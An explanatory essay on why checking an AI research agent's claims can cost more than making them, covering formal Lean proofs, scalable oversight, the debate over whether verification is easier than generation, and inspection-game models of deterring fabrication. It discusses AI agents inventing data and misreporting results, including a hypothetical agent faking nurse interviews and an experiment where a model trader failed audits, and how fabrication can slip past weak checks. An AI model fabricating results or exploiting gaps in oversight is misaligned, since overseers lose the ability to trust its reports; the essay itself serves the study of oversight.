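# When checking an AI system's claims costs more than making them

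## What making a claim costs and what checking it costs

An AI research agent is a program built on a large language model that chooses experiments, runs them, analyses the results and writes them up with little human help. An overseer, which may be a person, an institution or another AI model that people already trust, then has to decide whether to accept the agent's write-up. The overseer often cannot keep up with the agent. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in one batch in October 2026, and its models had worked on each for about three hours. A human referee can spend weeks checking a single paper.

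Suppose a hospital group asks an agent whether to replace the AI model that drafts its discharge letters with a smaller, cheaper one. The agent recommends the switch in a report based on a theorem, a training run and a set of interviews. The theorem limits how far the small model's output can differ from the large model's, and its proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The training run took three weeks on rented chips and cost $400,000, and afterwards the small model made no more errors than the large one. The agent interviewed forty nurses by phone during a trial that has since ended, and 31 of them preferred the new letters, but nobody recorded the calls.

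The making cost of a claim is the cost of producing the claim and the evidence offered for it. The checking cost is the cost to the overseer of finding out whether the claim is true, to the standard the decision needs. A cost asymmetry exists when the checking cost exceeds the making cost.

An honest training run shows hardly any asymmetry, since repeating it costs about as much as doing it did. But the overseer never sees the run. It sees a table of error rates, and an agent can write such a table for a few cents without training anything. For a false table, then, the gap is between a few cents and $400,000. (Whether an agent would gain by writing one depends on incentives as well as costs.)

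### Cheap, costly and uncheckable evidence

The overseer can easily check the Lean proof by running a program that returns a yes or a no. Checking the training run is expensive but possible with a large enough budget, and good records make it less expensive. Agents often leave such records out. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Seeds fix the chance element in training. Without them, somewhat worse numbers in a rerun could mean that the agent invented its table, or could be due to chance alone.

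The interviews are uncheckable evidence, meaning that the overseer has no practical way to test them. It could call the same nurses again, but it would learn what they think now, not what they said during the trial. Asking a second AI model whether the interviews sound plausible would take almost no effort, but it would not meet the standard in the definition of checking cost. Ding and colleagues rank model opinion lowest among verification signals and formal proof checkers highest.

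Delay can make a check expensive even when it takes little work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the human cost of verifying a task as w × t / S, where t is the time it takes for the truth to come out, S is the checker's stock of experience, and w is the wage that experience commands. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad venture-capital investment takes years. More experience lowers the cost only if the wage rises proportionally less, so an expert with twice the experience and three times the wage raises the cost by half. They then compare the cost with a budget, the most that anyone would pay for the check. Tasks that machines do cheaply but that people cannot check within the budget fall into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". The formula is a theoretical assumption, not a measurement, and it fits the nurses badly because more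 experience does not shorten the wait for a record that does not exist.

### Four tasks that people call checking

Researchers disagree over whether checking a claim is generally easier than making it, partly because "checking" covers several tasks, and the effort they take grows differently as the work gets longer.

A correct claim is easiest to confirm when it comes with a proof. The overseer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If the steps stay the same size, checking twice as many takes about twice as long. With real software, checking time can grow faster than the proof's length. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tested a machine-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was more than five times as long as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The proof took nearly twenty times as long as Mathlib to compile, according to The Next Web's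 *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Searching for an unknown flaw takes more reading. If exactly one of n steps is wrong, and a reader who reaches it notices with probability q, the reader will need 1/q readings on average. The last reading stops about halfway, so the search takes roughly n(1/q − 1/2) steps of reading. A reader who always notices the flaw reads half the work on average, while one who notices one time in four reads the equivalent of the whole work three and a half times. The amount of reading is proportional to length unless the flaw lies between two steps that are each fine alone, such as an assumption on page 3 that fails in the case treated on page 90. A work of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs to compare, and a work of 1,000 steps has 499,500.

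Checking an AI system's prose proof can take more work than producing it. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI offered answers to ten research-level problems and warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts that one attempt looked likely to be correct until experts and other readers criticised it. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog, Buzzard writes that a sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers from the October batch, and that none of the three came with Lean code.

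Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out can take very little work. The overseer reads the faulty step and whatever it depends on, and the length of the rest hardly matters. Buzzard gives the example of a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more, and a = b = c = 0 refutes it at once. Debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is meant to exploit how easily a flaw can be confirmed once it has been pointed out.

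An alleged flaw can still take a lot of work to confirm if the step is hard. In August 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample, with a Lean proof, to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebra built from a group determines the group. Within a day a critic alleged that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) report in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique and other readers found an apparent error in it, but the dispute was still going four weeks later. They also note that the formal statement includes the disputed property, defined in the standard way. Lean had accepted a proof of that statement, so the critic could be right only if something was wrong with the definitions. That left far less to argue about than the length of the dispute suggests.

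Establishing that no flaw exists is the hardest task, because the overseer can never stop early. Suppose one step in a thousand is wrong and a reader catches nine errors in ten. After one reading, a work of 1,000 steps still contains 0.1 errors on average, and a work of 10,000 steps contains one. A second reader who misses errors independently of the first brings the longer work back down to 0.1. The number of readers therefore has to rise slowly with length, so total reading time grows somewhat faster than the work does. Checking the training run is harder still, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a run's results can be misleading. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the scoring program may have a bug that no one has thought to look for.

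An overseer who has a formal proof does not need an open-ended search for counterexamples, because confirming every step of the proof shows that the theorem, as stated, has none.

### Training on approval

Developers also use overseers' verdicts to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system produces many answers, an overseer (or a model of the overseer's judgement) scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more frequent. Suppose the hospital's agent sometimes reports that 31 of 40 nurses are content when it made no calls, and sometimes reports truthfully that it reached only six. If the overseer cannot tell that the fuller report is false and gives it the higher score, training makes invented interviews more common. This can happen without the agent planning to deceive anyone. Catalini and colleagues likewise attribute such failures to optimisation for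 what people can measure, and warn against interpreting them as conscious rebellion.

Checking every answer properly would remove the false reward, but it would often take an unreasonable amount of work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to decide which laws a company has broken, given hundreds of pages of records. The model only answers yes or no for each law, but a human expert would have to read the records to produce one reliable training label.

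Scalable oversight is the search for methods by which a weaker overseer can reliably judge the work of a more capable system. In such methods, the effort of checking must grow much more slowly than the work being checked. Theorists have shown that no efficient check exists for arbitrary computations that draw on outside answers, such as human judgements or database look-ups. Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only computations whose result would stay the same if a small share of those answers were wrong. A false result then requires many false answers, so a modest sample will probably include one. In their experiment with an image classifier, the checker looked up a median of about 76 answers, although the largest computation used 67 million. Their method also requires being able to reset the AI system to an earlier state, so that it cannot adjust one answer to suit later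 questions.

### A proof that cost less to check than to make

Checking a claim doesn't always take more work than making it, and the clearest exceptions come from formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines these as proofs checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the work ran from 6 October to 16 November and filled 17 million lines of Lean. A prose draft had passed 250,000 pages, and nobody, not even Alpöge, could explain the argument from end to end. On 21 November, the people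 who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

Checking the proof took a modest amount of computing. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker went through the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in just under 28 minutes on 80. That is about 3.5 and 37 thread-hours, whereas finding the proof took almost six weeks. The proof's length still mattered, since some slower checkers had not produced a result two days after the release. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and all six checking programs accepted it in a single five-hour run, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

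Checking takes little work here because the maker has written everything out in Lean. Formalising a proof like this used to be prohibitively slow, but an overseer can now ask for a Lean version without demanding much extra work. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at some 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Next Web reported that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours the same year, at a cost in the millions of dollars, to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and that formalising and verifying the proof took another 17 hours (*OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*).

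The overseer still has to check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In the hospital's report, the theorem might hold only for letters of up to 200 words, while the accompanying prose describes a result about letters in general. Lean would still accept the proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that a theorem's assumptions may even be impossible to meet, which makes the theorem true but uninformative. Buzzard writes on Xena that of 290 results in OpenAI's October batch that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated the main theorem.

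Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis took two lines and used definitions that experts had already vetted. In the August release of ten results, Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. But those statements relied on 218 new definitions, and a reader has to compare each with its usual meaning. The statement of the Connes result is only 223 lines long, but few people have both the specialist knowledge and the fluency in Lean needed to judge it.

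Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can ever take over this reading. To compare a formal statement with an informal question mechanically, one would first have to formalise the question, and somebody would then have to judge that formalisation too. The argument shows that the process ends in a judgement about meaning, but not that this judgement must stay laborious, because machine-checked work can also supply evidence about a definition. Buzzard discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. In his view, the best evidence that they are right is that the proof goes through, because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

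## Is checking easier than making?

Some plans for making advanced AI safe assume that checking work is easier than making it. Alignment research studies how to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led this research at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems should do most of it. He argues that judging work takes less effort than producing it in most fields, including research in general and alignment research in particular. If so, people can let AI produce the research and spend their own time judging it.

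Leike finds the pattern in sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level, and in shopping, where buyers compare smartphones they could not build. He also cites the common belief among computer scientists that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. If the classes differ, some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

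For research, Leike's main evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections, so 77% is only about two fifths of the way from chance to full agreement. Committees can also agree and be wrong, since both can miss a well-hidden error.

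Leike accepts that none of this proves checking is easier than making in alignment research. But if such research were as hard to judge as to do, he argues, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and human research would be in trouble too. Wei Dai, commenting on Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), expects the opposite problem, that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. He guesses that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning how to recognise a good cipher, and nobody has proved it secure even now. Leike's 12 hours likewise leave out the years reviewers spent learning what to look for, although reviewers can use that training on many papers, and authors need it too.

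### Programs, sand and primes

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the appeal to P and NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show how common such problems are. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

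Christiano replied that the overseer doesn't need to be able to check every program. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. A worker can easily make a 12-inch pile, and you can see at a glance that it is tall enough. If the worker brings a pile of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can ask for a taller one instead. Likewise, someone might submit a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. Whether it halts is a deep question about mathematics, but the overseer can avoid it by asking for another program.

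A commenter offered a more clear-cut case. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows that the result is a product of exactly two primes. A person who sees only the result would have to factor it to find that out, and no published method can do that in practice for numbers of, say, 2,000 digits. John D. Cook uses the same arithmetic to make the opposite point in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), because anyone given the two factors can check them in a split second.

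Whether checking is easier here depends on what the maker hands over. Another commenter traced the difficulty to secret random choices. A checker who knows the maker's recipe can normally repeat it, but if the recipe used N secret random bits, there are 2^N possibilities to try. The person who picked the primes knows them, so an overseer who insists on seeing them can check the claim easily. This is a good reason to refuse claims without supporting evidence. But asking for evidence doesn't help the hospital in the earlier example, because the equivalent of the primes would be recordings of the nurses' interviews, and nobody made any.

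An overseer who sends work back will also reject good work that the maker can't show to be good. Leike thinks this is tolerable for alignment proposals, because an AI system can produce more of them, whereas accepting a bad one could be disastrous. The larger problem is that the overseer only sends back work that looks doubtful, so a flawed program that looks obviously correct gets through.

### The adversary and the critic

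Wentworth next argues that, with this kind of program, an adversary searches for cases that will fool the checker, including ones the checker feels sure about. Examples from ordinary work then prove little, because most colleagues are not trying to deceive their reviewers. Training on approval can produce the same kind of error without any intent to deceive.

Wentworth had earlier made this point as a counting argument in the discussion of Leike's post. Of all possible ten-page proposals, those that look good to a reviewer vastly outnumber those that look good and are good. One commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2^200 proposals look promising and 2^100 of them would work, a system that picked at random among the promising ones would be right once in 2^100 tries.

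Christiano answered that the same argument would apply equally to human researchers, who also have to impress reviewers and still do good work some of the time. A count of documents doesn't show how likely anyone is to write each one. He thinks the effort of fooling a reviewer should be compared with the effort of doing the job well. He grants that fooling is easier in a short review, but he expects good work to become the easier route quite quickly in a long one, where well-informed critics point out holes. Wentworth replied that people can partly trust the thinking behind a human researcher's proposal, while an AI system could more easily fake a line of thought that people can follow. They agreed that the crux is whether delegation becomes steadily safer as evaluation improves, or only once evaluation is almost perfect.

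Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether checking is easier. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve hard mathematics problems and then judge the steps of their own solutions. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. But a model that approved every step without reading it would score exactly the share it had got right, so the result shows only that the models did better than that. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions with known solutions. The stronger the model that produced an answer, the less often the judges caught its mistakes, although nobody had asked any model to deceive. These models were modest by 2026 standards, and the largest open one had 72 billion parameters.

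Christiano's main reply to the problem of an adversary is that the overseer can use another AI system as a critic. He agrees that an attacker has an advantage, because the attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But the overseer can ask the critic to do the searching. He says it may be quite easy to confirm a correct report of a security problem in code, even when it is extremely hard to tell whether the code has one.

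Insecure software is a good test of both views. Suppose a contractor's program has 100,000 lines, and one of them copies a customer's name into memory without checking its length. A reviewer could easily miss it, but a critic reports the line and supplies a 300-character name that lets an attacker take control. The reviewer can confirm that the attack works by running the program on an isolated machine and typing in the name, even without following the critic's explanation. Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability whose existence is really hard to confirm. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

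Now suppose the contractor repairs the line and the critic finds nothing more. The program may be secure, or the critic may have missed something. A clean result is evidence of security if the overseer knows how often the critic misses flaws, so one commenter went a little too far in objecting that an overseer can go on fixing reported problems forever without learning that none are left. If there was a 20% chance of a remaining flaw, and the critic finds nine flaws in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2.4%. But an adversary who knows which kinds of flaw the critic tends to miss will choose one of those. If the critic finds only one in ten of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 18%.

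A formal proof of security would spare the overseer this search. Wentworth argues in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that stating what you want in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code. AI systems have since made the proofs far easier to produce, but the overseer still has to check the formal statement being proved.

For software, then, Christiano is right that checking is easier than making when the task is to confirm a flaw that someone has pointed out, or a correct claim that comes with a proof. But Wentworth is right that establishing that no flaw exists can be harder than writing secure code, and that searching for an unknown flaw gets harder when the maker has selected for flaws that reviewers miss. Christiano's critic does that search for the overseer, which may save a great deal of work, but the overseer then depends on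 how well the critic searches.

Confirmation could also be harder outside software, where there is often no attack to run. Wentworth suggests that if juries are unreliable, lawyers must sometimes be pointing out holes in the other side's case that jurors can't see. Another commenter replied that jurors may instead misunderstand or ignore the legal standard. Experiments on debate provide better evidence, because researchers have encountered arguments whose faulty step neither debater can find.

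### Flaws that nobody notices

In the same exchange, Christiano says that people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replies that this is true only if nobody expects them to catch all or even most of it.

The remark also counts only the checks that succeeded. Suppose an auditor spends one day on each of 1,000 papers. Ten are fraudulent, each took its author 100 days, and the auditor exposes five. The auditor has worked 200 days for each exposure, and five frauds are still in print. Counting only the five successful checks makes each exposure seem to take one day. The comparison gets worse with AI agents, because they can invent results with so little effort.

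Christiano accepted part of this. He wrote that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud, not a very high one. That can discourage cheating if the penalty is large compared with the gain, but it is not enough when the overseer is relying on one particular claim and a single miss would be a disaster.

Wentworth also objects that some flaws may be so hard to confirm that people don't recognise them even when shown. People would mostly not know that they had encountered one, so anyone's not having noticed such flaws is weak evidence that they are rare.

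Noticing no flaws is weak evidence that flaws are rare if people seldom recognise them. Suppose a flaw occurs in either one program in ten or one in a thousand, and people recognise it 1% of the time. The probability of noticing nothing after examining 100 programs is 0.90 if the flaw is common and 0.999 if it is rare, so this result is only 1.1 times as likely when the flaw is rare. If people recognise the flaw half the time, the probabilities are 0.006 and 0.95, and the result is about 160 times as likely when the flaw is rare.

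Christiano's answer is that researchers should look where they are likely to notice a flaw. They can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred, instead of waiting for one that nobody can confirm. They can also work in fields where the truth comes out anyway, as it does when somebody breaks into a computer system. Both are good suggestions, and the first would show whether the difficulty rises as makers improve. The history of mathematics includes mistakes that were hard to find and mistakes that were hard to confirm. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake, which was not hard to confirm.

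Researchers can also plant the flaws themselves. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes a randomised trial that starts with a real answer from an AI system and a copy to which someone has added a subtle error. Each evaluator sees one of the two, with or without an AI assistant, and tries to find the error. Because the experimenters know where it is, they can count how often evaluators miss it, which is impossible with ordinary work. In an earlier OpenAI experiment on summaries, people who read AI-written criticism found 50% more flaws than people working alone.

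Such a trial measures detection only of the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. An audience member at Leike's talk also pointed out that an assistant might recognise signs of tampering rather than the error itself, and Leike agreed that these signs could be hard to remove.

### From easier to easy enough

In 2024 Wentworth extended his argument to shopping. He says most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them and would have paid to avoid. For example, he might work at a desk for hours before realising that the screen's height is hurting his neck. Manufacturers have little reason to fix problems that buyers don't notice.

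Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this answers a claim nobody had made, since Christiano's claim is that checking is easier than making, not that it is easy. A buyer who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator would still find it much harder to build a better one. This reply successfully defends the original claim and explains why it is sensible to buy refrigerators. But an overseer deciding whether to trust an AI system needs a check that catches the faults that matter, and a check that takes a hundredth of the effort of making can still miss them. Wentworth says that a single property that people can't check is enough to block delegation if safety depends on it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving its developers. Mark Xu, who works with Christiano's ideas, replied that deception takes many forms and that overseers can check for some of them.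 Finding those would at least warn developers that their training methods produce deceptive systems.

Leike's claim about alignment research is more limited than his slogan. In the 2022 discussion, he said unaided people were unlikely to be able to reliably keep out every bad proposal. He put his hope in people with AI assistance, who only need to be better at judging proposals than at producing them. In his 2023 talk, he said this would open up the research whose flaws people can confirm once someone points them out. He said a core difficulty is that nobody knows how to tell which proposals belong to that class.

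Some alignment research is clearly easier to check than to produce. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith counts experiments with measurable results and formal mathematics as comparatively easy to evaluate, and conceptual work as hard. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and scored the results on public tests. The best methods reduced the faults significantly. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike of Anthropic reports that researchers can now measure progress in several such areas but have hardly advanced on difficult tasks without clear criteria. He says today's work is still in "easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce.

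Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that a safety verdict depends on the tasks that lack clear criteria. One such task is judging whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in use. Another is combining many results, which may share a mistaken assumption and can lead to a wrong verdict even if each result is correct. They also expect AI agents to make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for hidden scheming under a file name that contains "scheming", where the model being tested can read it. That mistake is easy to confirm once somebody thinks to check the file name.

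In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment research can't rely on this, because an error in a safety assessment may become apparent only after developers have released a dangerous system.

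## When a false claim pays

The hospital's agent can invent a table of error rates with far less effort than the hospital would need to repeat the training run. Whether the agent benefits from inventing the table depends on what it gains if the hospital believes the numbers, what it loses if the hospital finds out, and how likely the hospital is to find out.

Let G be the agent's gain when the overseer accepts a false claim, compared with what an honest report would have earned. Let L be its loss, measured from the same point, when the overseer catches the falsehood. The overseer checks a claim with probability p, and a check exposes a false claim with probability d, the detection probability. The overseer therefore catches a false claim with probability pd, and the average payoff from lying is

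(1 − pd)G − pdL.

An honest report scores zero on this scale, so lying pays whenever this is positive. Rearranging gives the condition

pd < G/(G + L).

Suppose the agent gains 1 if a false claim succeeds and loses 4 if the overseer catches it. Lying is unprofitable if the chance of being caught is at least 1/5. If a check exposes half of all false claims, the overseer must check at least 40% of claims to reach that threshold. If a check exposes only one in ten, even checking every claim isn't enough, because the agent would gain 1 nine times in ten and lose 4 once, for an average gain of 0.5. The overseer would have to find a better check or raise the loss to at least 9. If the evidence can't be checked, no penalty is large enough, because the agent is never caught.

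So far, G covers only the reward, not the work an agent saves by lying. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) adds terms for the work of producing each kind of report. Its published condition has these two terms reversed, which would make fabrication easier to deter when it takes less work. The paper's own payoff formulas imply the opposite, since deterrence requires pd to be at least (G + work saved) / (G + L). If inventing the table saves the agent 0.5, the threshold in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and with d at 0.5 the overseer must check 60% of claims instead of 40%.

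### Why some false claims remain

The overseer must also decide whether a check is worth the money. Let c be the cost of a check, d the chance that it catches a false claim, and H the overseer's loss when it accepts one. If a share s of claims are false, a check saves the overseer sdH on average, so checking is worthwhile only if s is at least c/(dH). With H = 1,000, d = 0.5 and c = 10, at least 2% of claims must be false for checking to be worthwhile.

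Game theorists call this an inspection game, and in the 1960s they used such games to study arms-control inspections. With these numbers, the game is stable only when the overseer checks 40% of claims and 2% of claims are false. If every claim were true, checking would waste money, so the overseer would stop, and agents would then gain by lying. If more than 2% were false, the overseer would check everything, and agents would no longer gain by lying. No agent has to choose at random. If agents differ slightly in how much they would gain by lying, those with the most to gain lie and the others don't, and the overseer sees the same share of false claims.

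If the cost of a check rises from 10 to 100, the equilibrium share of false claims rises from 2% to 20%, although the agents' gains and losses haven't changed. A heavier penalty doesn't change the share. Raising the penalty L from 4 to 9 halves the checking rate needed to deter lying, from 40% to 20%, but the overseer responds by checking less, so false claims stay at 2%.

The overseer does much better if it can commit to a checking rate in advance. If it announces that it will check slightly more than 40% of claims, and the agents believe it, they no longer gain by lying, so the false claims disappear and the overseer pays only for the checks. When a check costs 10, that comes to about 4 per claim. Without the commitment, the overseer loses 20 per claim on average, whether it checks or not. With a commitment, a heavier penalty also helps, because the overseer can promise fewer checks. The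 promise is hard to keep, though, because once everyone is honest, every check looks like a waste, and an overseer short of money will be tempted to skip a few. It could pay an outside auditor in advance, or have a program pick the claims at random and publish the draw.

H includes only the damage that the overseer bears. Catalini and colleagues point out that firms using unverified agents keep the gains while other people carry much of the risk. If the hospital bore only a tenth of the damage from a false claim, H would fall from 1,000 to 100, and the equilibrium share of false claims would rise from 2% to 20%, just as if checks had become ten times as expensive. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms bear more of the damage.

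### Checking only the reports that pay

An overseer can also promise to check some kinds of report and not others. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which only one party knows the outcome unless someone pays to verify it. Suppose a bank lends to a shopkeeper. If she owed a share of her reported profit, she would gain by reporting a bad year, and the bank would have to audit her often. With an ordinary loan, she owes a fixed sum, and the bank examines her books only if she fails to pay. If she can pay, she gains nothing by lying about her profit. Under certain assumptions this is the best available contract, which helps explain why simple debt is so common.

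If the hospital's agent earns a reward only for recommending the cheaper model, the hospital can likewise check only those recommendations and accept any report that advises against switching. This saves a bank many checks because most borrowers repay, but it would save an overseer of research agents few if nearly every report were favourable. The basic theory also assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, so d is 1. That is probably closer to true of examining the shopkeeper's books than of reviewing a training run.

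### When missing evidence is bad news

An overseer can sometimes learn from what an agent doesn't hand over. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it at no cost. They concluded that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who offers no proof.

Suppose five agents have run experiments whose results are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the overseer, and each has a complete log. If the overseer values an undocumented result at the average, 3, the agents with 4 and 5 will show their logs. The average of the remaining results is then 2, so the agent with 3 will show its log too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the agent with 2 will also show its log. Only the agent with the worst result withholds its log, so the overseer can value an undocumented result at 1.

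An overseer has good reason to distrust a report that comes without random seeds or execution traces, because an agent can save them with almost no effort. This reasoning requires that the overseer knows the agent could have kept the records, that showing them is easy, and that the agent can't fake them. A log is not evidence for a report if the agent could have invented a convincing one for a few cents.

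The argument fails for the nurses' interviews. An agent that made forty calls without recording them and an agent that made none would both submit the same sentence with a number in it. The honest agent can't prove it made the calls, so the overseer can't use the missing recordings to tell which agent it is dealing with.

The overseer could ignore all such evidence, but that hurts honest agents. Suppose 60% of unrecorded interview reports are true, and the hospital gains 10 by acting on a true one and loses 20 by acting on a false one. It loses an average of 2 per report it acts on, so it does best to ignore them all. But it then gives up the 10 it would have gained from each true report, and agents that phoned the nurses get no credit and have no reason to do it again.

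Bańka and Chudziak's experiment shows how large this loss can be. One copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, proposed financial trades, and another approved or rejected them as a risk manager. About half of the trades were close to the risk limits but within them, so approving them was always correct. When the trader submitted only the trade, the risk manager was told to reject doubtful cases. It approved about 9% of the borderline trades when it never ran an audit and none when it always did. When the trader attached four short claims that a program could check, such as whether the trade was a hedge or a bet, the risk manager approved more than 96% of the borderline trades.

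A hospital can avoid the problem next time by telling agents, before they start, to record their interviews. A missing recording then counts against the agent, because an honest agent would have one. Rules that require authors to share their data work the same way, and they also lower c and raise d.

### What an AI agent stands to lose

For an AI agent in reinforcement learning, G and L are differences between scores. Suppose the hospital's agent scores 1 if the overseer believes its invented report that 31 of 40 nurses are content, 0 if the overseer catches the invention, and 0.4 if it honestly reports that it reached only six nurses. Then G is 0.6 and L is 0.4, so the overseer has to catch more than 60% of inventions to make honesty the better strategy.

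Developers can lower that threshold by changing the scores. If an invented claim that gets caught scores −2 instead of 0, L becomes 2.4 and the threshold falls to 20%. Raising the honest report's score from 0.4 to 0.8 also lowers it to 20%, with no negative scores. This may be safer, because a harsh penalty also applies to honest reports that the overseer mistakes for false ones. No penalty will favour honesty if checks flag honest reports as often as false ones.

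The formula fits training better than human institutions in some ways, because developers can choose L freely and can commit to a checking rate by writing it into the training program. But the condition has to hold separately for each kind of claim the agent can distinguish. If developers check all the mathematics and none of the interviews, they may check 40% of claims overall, but the agent can still learn that it gains by inventing interviews.

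Another difficulty is that a large but rare penalty may never be applied during training. In theory, a small chance of a huge loss deters as well as a moderate chance of a moderate one. With G at 1 and L at 499, the overseer needs to catch only one lie in 500. A person who reads about such a penalty may take it seriously without ever suffering it, but training changes a model through the scores it receives. If the agent lies in one answer per thousand, then 100,000 training answers contain about 100 lies, and there is an 82% chance that the overseer catches none of them. Training would then have rewarded every lie. With L at 4 and a one-in-five chance of catching each lie, the overseer would catch about 20.

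Even outside training, a model may respond to a penalty described to it, since it learned from text in which people respond to penalties. Bańka and Chudziak's experiment gives some evidence on this. Each trade was a separate encounter, so the trader couldn't learn from earlier penalties. The risk manager audited 30% of proposals, and the experimenters assumed that an audit always revealed the truth. They varied the gain from an approved trade and the penalty for a failed audit. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, the threshold is 33%, so lying pays slightly. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 67%, and lying pays much more. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, it is 20%, and lying doesn't pay.

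An agent that followed these incentives would lie in the first two cases and stop in the third. The trader failed 20% of audits in each of the first two cases and 17% in the third. Bańka and Chudziak take this as a sign that audits restrain strategic misreporting. The small drop suggests some response to a heavier penalty, but the trader behaved almost the same whether or not the incentives favored lying, contrary to the deterrence condition. Newer models may calculate more carefully.

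The same experiment tested how much of a report an overseer has to check. When the risk manager checked one randomly chosen claim out of four, 0.6% of the trades it approved broke the rules. When it checked all four, 1.0% did, a difference within the noise. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of a random check deters false claims throughout the report.

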